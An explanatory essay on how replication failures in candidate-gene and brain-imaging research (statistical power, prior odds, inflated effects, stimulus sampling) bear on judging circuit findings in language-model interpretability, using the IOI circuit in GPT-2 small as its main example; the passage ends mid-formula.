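# Lessons from replication failures in genetics and brain imaging for interpreting neural networks

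## What candidate-gene studies, brain imaging and circuit analysis try to find

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its outputs. They typically conclude that a few components, out of thousands, carry out a particular behaviour. Candidate-gene studies similarly link a human trait to one gene, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies link a mental task to a region of the brain. Both of these older fields produced large literatures in which many findings did not replicate, meaning that researchers who repeated the work with new data did not get the same result. Geneticists and brain imagers have since learned a good deal about why. Only some of their explanations apply to neural networks, and it matters which, because some researchers hope to base claims about the safety of AI systems on findings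 about their internals.

### Candidate-gene studies

Many human genes come in several versions, or alleles. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene because of its supposed role in the body, then check whether one of its alleles is more common in people with a disease (the cases) than in people without it (the controls). Kwon and Goate (2000), in *The Candidate Gene Approach*, explain the method for research on alcoholism, where the obvious candidates are the genes for the enzymes that break down alcohol. Researchers also need a variant within the gene that is common enough to compare between the two groups, preferably one that alters the resulting protein.

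Researchers had good reasons to trust the candidate-gene approach. Family, twin and adoption studies had shown that heredity plays a large part in many disorders, so there had to be genes to find. For depression, a pooled analysis of five twin studies with more than 21,000 people put the genetic contribution at 37%, according to *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder*. The method was also quick and cheap because it worked with unrelated volunteers, whereas the older linkage mapping needed families with several affected members.

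The candidate-gene approach worked for Alzheimer's disease. The protein ApoE binds tightly to beta-amyloid, the material of the plaques in patients' brains, and earlier family studies had pointed to a region of chromosome 19 that includes the ApoE gene. When researchers compared 30 patients with 91 controls, they found one allele, E4, far more often among the patients. The effect was large enough to detect in those 121 people, and many later studies confirmed the link.

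Depression seemed well suited to the same approach. Many antidepressants act on the serotonin transporter, a protein that regulates serotonin in the brain, so its gene was a natural choice to test. The review *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, with few robust findings.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and effect sizes

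Researchers judge such a link by its p-value and odds ratio. In that review, a pooled analysis of 39 studies, with 6,836 cases and 14,903 controls, linked a variant of the serotonin transporter gene to depression with a p-value of 0.007 and an odds ratio of 1.09.

The reasoning starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find. Here, it is that the allele is equally common in people with and without depression. Even if that is true, any two groups of people will differ a little by luck. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With a p-value of 0.007, luck alone would produce such a difference about seven times in a thousand. The chance that the gene is irrelevant also depends on how plausible the gene was before the study, so it is a mistake to read this p-value as a 0.7% chance that the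 gene is irrelevant, as people often do.

By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, and about one in twenty tests of true null hypotheses will give one at that threshold. A false negative is a non-significant result when the effect is real. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), geneticists test variants across the whole genome without choosing a gene in advance, and they require a p-value below 0.00000005. The usual threshold in candidate-gene work was 0.05, according to a comparison in *The Contribution of Genetic Modifiers to Ovarian Cancer Risk*.

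The effect size measures how big the difference is, which a p-value alone does not show. One way to express it is the odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the allele among cases divided by the odds among controls. If the allele makes up 43% of the gene copies in controls, roughly its frequency in the review, an odds ratio of 1.09 means it makes up about 45% in cases. With more than 20,000 people in the analysis, that gap of two percentage points is enough for a p-value of 0.007.

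### From brain scan to coloured map

An fMRI scanner detects nerve cell firing indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become active, the body sends them fresh blood carrying more oxygen than they use. Oxygen-rich blood disturbs a magnetic field less than oxygen-poor blood does, so the signal from that spot rises. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, put the typical rise at only 0.6–0.8% of the baseline signal, with a peak four to six seconds after the neurons become active.

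In one example, a volunteer alternates between tapping her fingers for 30 seconds and resting for 30 seconds, while the scanner records an image of her whole brain about every two seconds. Each image consists of small boxes called voxels. *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (Lindquist, 2008) gives the usual scale as roughly 100,000 voxels per image, 100 to 2,000 images per session and 10 to 40 volunteers.

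The raw images are not yet comparable. The scanner captures the brain slice by slice, so researchers first shift the slices to a common time. They correct for head movements, warp every brain to fit a standard template (so that a given voxel means roughly the same place in everyone) and blur the images a little to suppress noise. Software then fits the same small model at each voxel separately:

signal = β × expected response + nuisance terms + noise

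The expected response is the on-off pattern of the tapping, delayed and smoothed to match the slow change in blood flow. The nuisance terms account for things like scanner drift. The effect size β measures how strongly this voxel's signal follows the tapping. Dividing β by its uncertainty gives a t statistic, and a t far from zero would be unlikely under the null hypothesis that the voxel has nothing to do with tapping. The researchers combine the volunteers' results into one t statistic per voxel, choose a threshold, colour the voxels that pass it and lay the colours over an anatomical picture. They usually publish a list of the coordinates where the map peaks (Samartsidis, Montagna and colleagues, 2016, *The coordinate-based meta-analysis of neuroimaging data*).

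So the colours show the strength of evidence, not the amount of brain activity. A voxel with a modest but very regular response can appear brighter than one with a large, erratic response. False positives get the same colours as real effects, and a scan of a dead salmon once appeared to show brain activity for this reason.

### Probing, patching and ablating a network

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over both groups because they can read every number in the system they study. A language model takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block. A head moves information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP processes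 the information at each position. Every head and MLP reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a given text are its activations.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to models that encode linguistic properties their task did not require. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary learned during training. Researchers call these entries features and name them, often by reading the texts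 on which each one is active.

Researchers only observe the network with both tools, so they interfere with a component to learn what it contributes. Ablation removes the component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used averages in *Interpretability in the Wild* because they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. This may be because later components depend on the usual level of the signal.

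Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on a different input, which allows a narrower question than ablation does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating a component can impair the model's output if the component handles any feature of that prompt, including the fact that the text is in English. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

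A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers first found circuits by hand, working backwards from the output, and now often use software that prunes the connections with the least effect (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). With either method, they usually test the circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely what remains reproduces the full model's behaviour.

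### One example by hand

The standard test case for circuits is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a demonstration for TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 70% on a very similar sentence. Wang and colleagues introduced IOI as a benchmark for GPT-2 small, and researchers still use it, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

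Researchers usually score the task by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure for finding the heads responsible. The round numbers below are invented.

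1. Clean run. Give the model "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and save the output of every head. The score, Mary minus John, is 3.5.
2. Corrupted run. Change one word: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now "John" is correct, so the same score, still Mary minus John, comes out at −3.5.
3. Patched run. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with its saved value from the clean run, and let the rest of the network compute as normal. The score moves to −2.1.
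4. Change in the score. The patch has recovered 1.4 points of a gap of 7, so the effect is (−2.1 − (−3.5)) / (3.5 − (−3.5)) = 0.20. Zero would mean no change, and 1 a complete return to "Mary".
5. Keep or drop. Repeat this for all 144 heads and average over many prompts (Zhang and Nanda used 500). They count a head as detected if its effect lies at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. If the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.04, the cut-offs are −0.07 and 0.09. The head with 0.20 stays. A head that only moves the score from −3.5 to −3.4 has an effect of 0.01 and drops out. A head with −0.10 would stay too, because it pushes towards the wrong name.

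The result depends on which word differs between the two prompts. Both prompts call for a name, so a head that only registers that a name should come next behaves the same way on both, and the patch cannot reveal it. The procedure above finds heads that are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, finds heads that the behaviour needs.

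Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which changes a head's influence only along chosen routes through the network, and identified 26 heads in seven groups. In the main steps of their account, some heads mark that "John" occurs twice, others use that mark to steer attention away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. With the heads outside the circuit ablated, the circuit scores 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, a faithfulness of 87%.

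### Safety claims about circuits

Researchers hope to extend circuit analysis from harmless behaviour, such as a model's handling of John and Mary, to behaviour that matters, such as deceiving users or helping someone build a weapon. A circuit-level safety claim is a statement that a model is safe or unsafe in some respect because of what a particular component, feature or circuit inside it does. There are three kinds of these claims, and evidence for one kind can provide almost no support for another.

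The most direct claim is that a component does X, for example that a particular group of heads makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Patching and ablation provide direct evidence about such a claim, though Hu and colleagues warn that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. The same drop in the score may fit several explanations of the component's role.

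It is harder to support a claim that something is absent or inactive, such as that a model has no circuit for deception, or that a feature linked to deception stayed inactive throughout a test. Here the reassuring answer is the null hypothesis, so the error to fear is a false negative. How strongly a null result supports the claim depends on how likely the search was to detect the circuit or activity if it were present.

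Another kind of claim is that changing a component removes a danger, for example that ablating a few features leaves a model unable to help with a pathogen. This holds only if nothing else in the network takes over the component's function. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name instead. They were right that the Name Mover Heads copy the name, but this did not mean that removing those heads would remove the behaviour.

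### The shape of the search

| Field | Possible locations | Score at each | Story about the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate genes | Thousands of genes, many with several variants | Difference in allele frequency between cases and controls | This gene's protein affects the disorder |
| fMRI | About 100,000 voxels | t statistic | This region handles the mental task |
| Circuits | In GPT-2 small, 144 heads, or about 2,300 pairs of head and position in a 16-token sentence | Change in the logit difference after a patch | These heads carry out the steps of an algorithm |

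A single candidate-gene study often looked at one gene, so the search was spread across many laboratories, while an fMRI team or a circuit researcher can test all the candidates in one study.

In all three fields, repeating the study with new data would change the scores somewhat. Geneticists would recruit different people, and brain scans are noisy. A network's activations on a given prompt are repeatable, but the effect of a patch varies from prompt to prompt. The top-ranked locations therefore include some that matter most and some that scored high by chance.

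Researchers explain a result after they find it, and a plausible explanation is rarely hard to come up with. A biologist can give a reason why almost any gene active in the brain might affect mood. Circuit researchers can test their explanations in ways that a geneticist with only a table of allele counts cannot. After concluding that the Name Mover Heads copy names, Wang and colleagues checked whether these heads would copy whatever name they were directed to. The heads did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

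## Small samples and unlikely hypotheses

A significant result with a plausible explanation may still be false. How likely it is to be true depends on the p-value, how plausible the hypothesis was before the test, and how likely the test was to detect a real effect.

### The share of positive findings that are true

The power of a study, 1−β, is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The probability of a false negative is β, and the significance threshold, usually 0.05, is α. The prior odds, R, are the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test.

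Suppose geneticists test 10,100 gene variants, of which 100 affect a trait, so the prior odds are 1 to 100. With power of 20%, they detect 20 of the 100 real effects. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about 500 of the 10,000 irrelevant variants also come out significant. Of the roughly 520 positive findings, only 20, or about 4%, are true.

The general formula follows the same steps. For every false hypothesis there are R true ones. Each true hypothesis produces a positive result with probability 1−β, and each false one with probability α. The share of positive findings that are true, known as the positive predictive value (PPV), is therefore

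PPV = (1−β)R / ((1−β)R + α)

With α at 0.05, it takes these values:

| Prior odds | PPV at 20% power | PPV at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 1 to 10 | 29% | 62% |
| 1 to 100 | 4% | 14% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Larger samples raise power, but at this threshold a positive result for a very unlikely hypothesis would still probably be false. At odds of 1 to 100, even a study with perfect power would have a PPV of only 17%.

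A significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by (1−β)/α. With α = 0.05, that factor is 4 at 20% power and 16 at 80%. If the odds start at 1 to 100, researchers would need four significant results in a row from independent studies with 20% power before the hypothesis became more likely true than false, or two in a row with 80% power.

All this assumes that researchers run one test per hypothesis and report it whatever the outcome. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* lists experimenter bias, along with power and prior odds, as an influence on how far to trust a significant finding. Bias makes the actual share of true findings lower than the formula's result. Power is the easiest of the three to improve, because researchers can recruit more people.

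### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

Low power has another effect, even when the hypothesis is true. Every estimate differs from the true value by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. To be significant at the 0.05 level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Take a true effect of exactly one standard error. If many teams ran the same study, their estimates would form a bell curve centred on 1, and only about 17% of them would be significant. Every significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 1.96 times the truth, because a smaller one would not have passed. Their average is

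1 + φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)) = 1 + 0.252 / 0.169 ≈ 2.5

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. So the average significant positive estimate is about 2.5 times the true effect, though nobody has done anything wrong.

A study has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reaching that power takes roughly eight times as many people as a study in which the true effect equals one standard error. At 80% power, significant estimates exceed the truth by only about an eighth on average.

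Exaggerated estimates also lead to follow-up studies that are too small. Suppose a second team trusts the inflated estimate and recruits a quarter more people than the first team, which would give 80% power if the estimate were right. The real power is about 20%, so about four in five such replications would fail even though the effect exists. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a finding unless the new study was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the original team reported.

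### The serotonin transporter from 1996 to 2017

The most studied variant in depression research lies next to the serotonin transporter gene, in DNA that controls how much of the transporter a cell makes. It has a short and a long form, and the short form appears to reduce production, according to *Depression research*. In 1996 Lesch and colleagues reported that people with the short form scored slightly higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. The same group repeated the result with new volunteers, but other groups could not. The largest study to use the same personality questionnaire, with more than 4,000 people, showed no link.

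Studies that tried to link the variant directly to depression also gave mixed results. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation. In a long-term study of 847 New Zealanders, they reported that stressful events such as losing a job or getting divorced raised the risk of depression more in carriers of the short form. If the gene mattered only under stress, studies that ignored stress would naturally disagree. The paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018, and many of the researchers who cited it went on to look for similar interactions between genes and environment. These are harder to detect than a direct effect of the same size, because researchers have to compare differences between subgroups.

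Researchers tried to settle the matter with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. For the direct link, *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists five meta-analyses of the same variant, three significant and two not. Among the significant ones, the estimated effect shrank as the number of cases grew, as it would if small samples exaggerated effects. The odds ratio was 1.20 with 275 cases, 1.11 with 3,752 and 1.09 with 6,836.

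The meta-analyses of the interaction with stress disagreed even more. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* describes two early ones, covering 5 and 14 studies, that showed no interaction. In 2014 Sharpley and colleagues pooled 81 studies and got a p-value of 0.0000009 for the interaction. Bleys and colleagues later reported a small but significant interaction, with an odds ratio of 1.18, from data on 51,449 people. In the same year, Culverhouse and colleagues found no evidence of a strong interaction, according to *HTR1A, TPH2, and 5-HTTLPR Polymorphisms*.

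The last of these analyses deserves the most weight because Culverhouse and colleagues preregistered their plan, publishing it before they saw the results, and worked from the original data on 38,802 people instead of published summaries. A meta-analysis of published summaries inherits any exaggeration in those studies, and pooling more of them makes the p-value smaller without reducing the bias. Critics of a positive meta-analysis from 2011 also objected that it was far too inclusive, with hip fractures among its outcomes. They added that the studies closest in design to Caspi's were the least likely to reproduce the result, the opposite of what one would expect from a real effect.

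### Eighteen genes and up to 443,264 people

In 2019 a team of geneticists tested the best-known candidate genes for depression in a single study. They searched the biomedical literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for a link with depression. The serotonin transporter variant featured in 38% of the studies. For 16 of the genes, one variant had received much of the attention, and the team preregistered an analysis of those 16 variants.

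Their data came from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers, and from an international collection of depression studies. Sample sizes ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure. They used eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, so that no one could blame a failure on the choice of measure. They also checked whether each variant mattered more in people who had suffered childhood abuse, trauma as adults or economic hardship. Their significance threshold was 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which favoured the candidate genes because it allowed for the number of variants but not for the many ways they tested each one.

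Only one of more than 120 tests for a direct effect passed. It found that each copy of a variant of the gene COMT changed the score for current severity by less than 2% (p = 0.002). Among so many tests, one such result could easily be luck. None of the tests for interactions with environment passed. Childhood abuse itself had a large effect on depression (odds ratio 1.66), but the serotonin transporter variant barely changed that effect (interaction odds ratio 0.988, p = 0.914).

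Earlier researchers might have picked the right genes but the wrong variants within them, so the team then combined the evidence from common variants across each gene. One gene, for the dopamine receptor DRD2, stood out in the international data but not in UK Biobank. As a set, the 18 candidate genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

The Colorado team ran a simulation to test a common objection from defenders of candidate genes, that very large studies measure depression crudely, by questionnaire, and so miss effects that a careful small study would find. The team assumed an effect just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to detect half the time, then replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma with coin tosses. A sample as large as theirs would still have detected the effect almost every time. One remaining weakness is that UK Biobank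 had not measured the transporter variant directly. The team inferred it from neighbouring DNA, using a method that was about 92% accurate or better when they checked it on other people.

They also tried to replicate 16 findings from a GWAS of depression in UK Biobank, and only three passed the same threshold. They expected about that many, since the effects were so small that the median power was 14%. The candidate genes' failure to replicate is much more informative, because researchers had claimed effects large enough to detect in a few hundred people.

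The typical older study had almost no chance of detecting effects of a realistic size. In the largest GWAS of depression at the time, the variant with the strongest evidence had an odds ratio of 1.044, and a study would need about 34,100 people to detect it with 80% power even at the 0.05 threshold. The median sample in 103 studies of candidate genes and environment from 2000 to 2009 was 345. A study of 345 people, half cases and half controls, has about 6% power to detect a direct effect of that size, barely above the 5% false positive rate. Significant estimates in the right direction would average an odds ratio of about 1.4, and roughly one significant result in five would point the wrong way. Yet 65% of the 103 studies reported positive results, far more than such low power would produce, so selective reporting or flexible analysis must also have contributed.

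Some researchers still defend the hypothesis. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a meta-analysis from 2022, pooled 22 studies and showed an interaction only when the stress was chronic and researchers assessed depression within a year of it ending. The Colorado team did not test that exact combination, so their data do not rule it out. But each time a hypothesis gains a new condition after a failure, its prior odds should fall, because there are many conditions to choose from. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from 2026, similarly argues that interactions between candidate genes and exercise are often biologically plausible, but that any single common variant is unlikely to have a large and repeatable effect when the risk of depression is spread over so many genes.

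Some candidate-gene findings did replicate, such as the link between ApoE and Alzheimer's disease. ApoE's effect was large enough to give even a small study reasonable power, and earlier family studies had made its prior odds much better than those of a gene chosen on biological grounds alone. ApoE was also among the 18 candidates for depression, and an earlier meta-analysis had found a significant association. But the 2019 data showed no detectable direct effect of ApoE on any measure of depression, with a smallest p-value of 0.09.

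### Power in brain imaging

In *Power failure* (2013), Button and colleagues estimated the power of 730 neuroscience studies, meaning each study's chance of detecting the effect it was testing for. The true effects were unknown, so they used the pooled effect from each of 49 meta-analyses as the best available estimate. The median power was 21%. For brain imaging it was 8%, according to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*.

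*Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017), a reanalysis of the same 730 studies, showed that power varied widely around the median. Some areas of neuroscience had much higher power than others, and candidate-gene studies were among the worst. Power was also extremely low in the meta-analyses that gave a null result, partly because of how it is calculated. If the true effect is zero, the calculated power will be close to 5% however many people took part.

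In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) examined studies in which researchers scan many people and ask whether differences in their brains go with differences in a trait such as intelligence or symptoms of mental illness. They used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total and measured each association by its correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

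The associations were tiny. In the main dataset, of American children, the median correlation was 0.01 in absolute size, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest that replicated in a separate half of the sample was 0.16. A typical imaging study has about 25 participants. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate even the largest of these effects by a factor of at least 2.5. Two samples of 25 people from the same population could lead to opposite conclusions about the same association.

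Even with 1,000 people, which most imaging researchers would consider a large sample, studies would still miss at least three quarters of the effects, and half of the significant associations would be estimated at twice their real size or more. Marek and colleagues also counted how often a significant result would be significant again in a second sample of the same size. At a threshold of 0.05, this happened about 5% of the time with fewer than 500 people and 25% of the time with nearly 2,000. A stricter threshold reduced false positives but made replication less likely, because only the most inflated estimates passed it.

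These figures do not apply to all fMRI studies. Marek and colleagues point out that small samples are often enough to map which regions respond to a task, or to study the effects of a brain injury or a treatment. In those studies, which include the finger-tapping experiment, researchers compare the same person under different conditions or look at changes large enough to stand out.

The sharpest dispute was over multivariate methods, which combine measurements from the whole brain to predict a trait. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued that these methods often don't require thousands of people. They trained multivariate models on scans of about 1,000 young adults and estimated accuracy by cross-validation, which means testing a model on people whose data were not used to train it. For five of the six traits they tried,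 between 75 and 500 people were enough for replicable predictions.

Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to*, ran the same code on the larger and more varied dataset of American children. Of 64 associations, 31% replicated with 1,000 people, 14% with 500 and none with 75. They pointed out that Spisak's team had chosen age and five closely related measures of mental ability, which are easier to predict than most traits. Spisak and colleagues had warned against generalising from so few traits in such uniform data. They made a good case that some effects need only moderate samples, but a researcher starting on a new trait does not know whether its effects are among them.

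Researchers can also gain power without recruiting thousands of people. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, found that for scans of up to 20 minutes, doubling the time per person improved prediction about as much as doubling the number of people. For longer scans, adding people helped more. With 14-minute scans, increasing the sample from 200 to 700 people raised the accuracy of predicted mental ability (the correlation between predicted and actual scores) from 0.33 to 0.45. Keeping 200 people and lengthening the scans to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40.

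The choice of participants matters too. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, examined how grey matter volume changes with age. When they sampled mostly young and mostly old people from UK Biobank, fewer than 100 were enough for the result to replicate 80% of the time. When most participants were near the middle of the age range, it took about 200. The biology was the same in both cases, but a wider spread of ages made the effect larger relative to the noise, which increased power without adding participants.

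### Language genes in the scanner

In *Genetic Variants of FOXP2 and KIAA0319/TTRAP/THEM2 Locus* (2012), Pinel and colleagues combined a candidate-gene study with fMRI. They scanned 94 healthy people during a reading task and compared brain activity between carriers of different gene variants. They had good reasons for choosing these genes, since rare mutations in FOXP2 cause a severe speech disorder and other researchers had linked the KIAA0319/TTRAP/THEM2 genes to dyslexia. Their findings included three associations between a variant and activity in a particular language region.

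The effects were surprisingly large. For two of the variants, carriers and non-carriers differed by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group typically vary. If the effects were really this large, a study of about 40 people would have an 80% chance of detecting each of the three.

In 2019 researchers in the Netherlands and at MIT repeated the test with 427 people from two separate collections. They used the same variants and the same brain locations, and could have detected effects less than a third as large for those two variants. None of the three associations replicated in either collection or in the combined data. Because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too weak to detect one, the team also compared how well the data fitted "no effect" and "some effect". Most of these comparisons clearly favoured no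 effect, but two in the smaller groups were inconclusive.

By then other laboratories had built on the 2012 findings, testing the same variants for links to speech learning, reading accuracy and answers on personality questionnaires. Those studies produced some significant results, but they measured different things and sometimes reached opposite conclusions about which allele was better. None directly repeated the original experiment.

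### What odds a proposed circuit deserves

The odds that a proposed circuit is real, before any test, depend heavily on how specific the claim is. If Wang and colleagues are right that 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small belong to the IOI circuit, the odds that a randomly chosen head plays some part in the task are roughly 1 to 5, far better than the odds for any candidate gene for depression. A significant result from a test with 80% power would raise the probability that the head plays a part to nearly 80%.

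The claim that a head does one particular job is less likely before testing. The 26 heads fall into seven groups, so an average group has fewer than four, and the odds that a randomly chosen head belongs to a given group are about 1 to 38. The same test result would raise the probability to only about 30%. The claim that the circuit consists of exactly these 26 heads is far less likely still, because there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144.

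The odds can be even worse for features from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose that 10 features in a dictionary of 10,000 respond specifically to deception. The odds that a feature picked at random is one of them are about 1 to 1,000, and one significant result would raise the probability only to 1.6%.

But researchers rarely choose hypotheses at random. They propose a head or a feature because something about it suggests a role, just as geneticists chose the serotonin transporter because antidepressants act on it. A plausible story like this should raise the odds that the hypothesis is true. It multiplies them by the probability of finding so good a story if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding one if it is false. If a biologist could tell a plausible story for every gene that affects depression, and for half of the genes that do not, then having a story only doubles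 the odds, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 500.

The 2019 study gives a rough idea of this ratio for depression. Since the 18 candidate genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes, the stories behind them had provided almost no information about which genes mattered. Individual parts of the stories may well have been correct. Antidepressants act on the serotonin transporter, and mutations in FOXP2 cause a speech disorder. But for a study of a few hundred people to detect the transporter variant's effect, the variant had to reduce production of the protein, the reduction had to alter serotonin signalling, the altered signalling had to affect mood, and that effect had to be large. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 6%. It is easy to overestimate that chance because each step sounds reasonable by itself.

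The hypothesis about ApoE had better support, because the family studies would probably not have pointed to an irrelevant gene. Interpretability researchers can also look for evidence that they would be unlikely to find if their hypothesis were false. A fitting name for a feature is weak evidence if they could have found one for most features. The copying test for the Name Mover Heads is more informative, because an average head does badly on it.

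A team can also measure how much evidence its explanations provide. It could give colleagues a mix of heads that scored highly under patching and heads chosen at random, without saying which are which, and ask them to explain what each head does. If the colleagues produce convincing explanations for half of the random heads, a convincing explanation can at most double the odds.

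## What counts as the sample when the subject is a neural network

Brain imaging researchers have to recruit and scan another volunteer to enlarge their sample, but circuit researchers can generate more prompts with almost no effort. They usually start from a template with blanks, such as "Then, [A] and [B] went to the [place]. [B] gave a [object] to". With 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects, this template yields almost four million prompts. A test on a few thousand of them can detect tiny effects, but it covers only one sentence pattern in one network.

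### Units of replication

A unit of replication is what researchers change when they check whether a result still holds. In circuit research, the smallest unit is the prompt, followed by the template and then the task, such as indirect object identification (IOI). To test a result beyond a single network, researchers can train the same design on the same data with a different seed, the number that determines the network's random starting values. They can also test a model of another size or from another family, a group of models that share a design and a training recipe.

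| What researchers vary | What stays the same | Claim that a consistent result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Template, task and network | The circuit handles this sentence pattern in this network |
| Template | Task and network | The circuit handles the task in this network |
| Task | Network | The component does a general job, such as copying names, in this network |
| Training seed | Design and training data | Training this design on this data tends to produce the circuit |
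| Model | Family | The circuit appears across sizes within the family |
| Model family | Broad features, such as predicting the next token | Language models in general tend to have the circuit |

Ten thousand prompts from one template support the first claim very strongly and the second hardly at all.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into this problem with words. Suppose a team finds that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and concludes that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs. If "chair" evokes a strong response for a reason unrelated to grammar, it will do so in most volunteers, and scanning more of them will only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

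Statisticians treat a factor as fixed if the study includes every case of interest, and as random if the study includes only some of them. In 1973, Herbert H. Clark criticised psychologists for treating their chosen words as fixed, and called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that false positive rates could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

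Brain imaging researchers made the same mistake with pictures and sounds. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 experiments and judged that 63 should have allowed for variation between stimuli. They knew of no earlier fMRI experiment that had treated both volunteers and stimuli as random. They then reanalysed data from 111 people who looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three simple shapes. In the standard analysis, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more strongly to faces than to shapes (z = 26, where z is the effect divided by its uncertainty). When they allowed for differences between individual faces, z fell to 2.8. For the difference between angry and fearful faces, z fell from 3.3 to 0.7, so the data no longer gave good evidence for that difference.

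The estimated effects hardly changed but became far less certain. With only a few stimuli, researchers may be unable to get a significant result however many people they scan. In another dataset, the software chose arithmetic problems for each volunteer from a pool of more than 7,000, and the correction reduced the average z by only 4%. Nearly everyone heard the same six stories in that dataset's story task, where the average z fell by 45%.

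The correction is unnecessary when the stimuli cover every case of interest, as in a study of single-digit numbers that uses all ten. Researchers can also reduce the bias by matching stimuli carefully, according to Schuurman's (2011) summary of a reply to Clark. Circuit researchers already do something similar when they compare clean and corrupted prompts that differ by one word. The comparison removes differences in overall score between templates, but a head can still have a large effect in one template and almost none in another.

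### A thousand prompts from five templates

Suppose researchers patch one head on 1,000 IOI prompts, 200 from each of five templates. The overall average effect is 0.10, where 1 would mean that patching fully restores the right name. The averages for the five templates are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.24. Within each template, the effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.10.

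If the researchers treat the prompts as 1,000 independent observations, the standard deviation is 0.129 and the standard error is 0.129/√1000, or about 0.004. The average is then about 25 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.092 to 0.108.

Treating the templates as the sample gives five observations with a standard deviation of 0.091, so the standard error is 0.091/√5, or about 0.04. The average is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is not significant with five observations (p = 0.07), and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21.

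The first analysis is reasonable for a claim about these five templates, and the second for a claim about IOI sentences in general. For the general claim, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) has two parts:

variance between templates / number of templates + variance within templates / number of prompts

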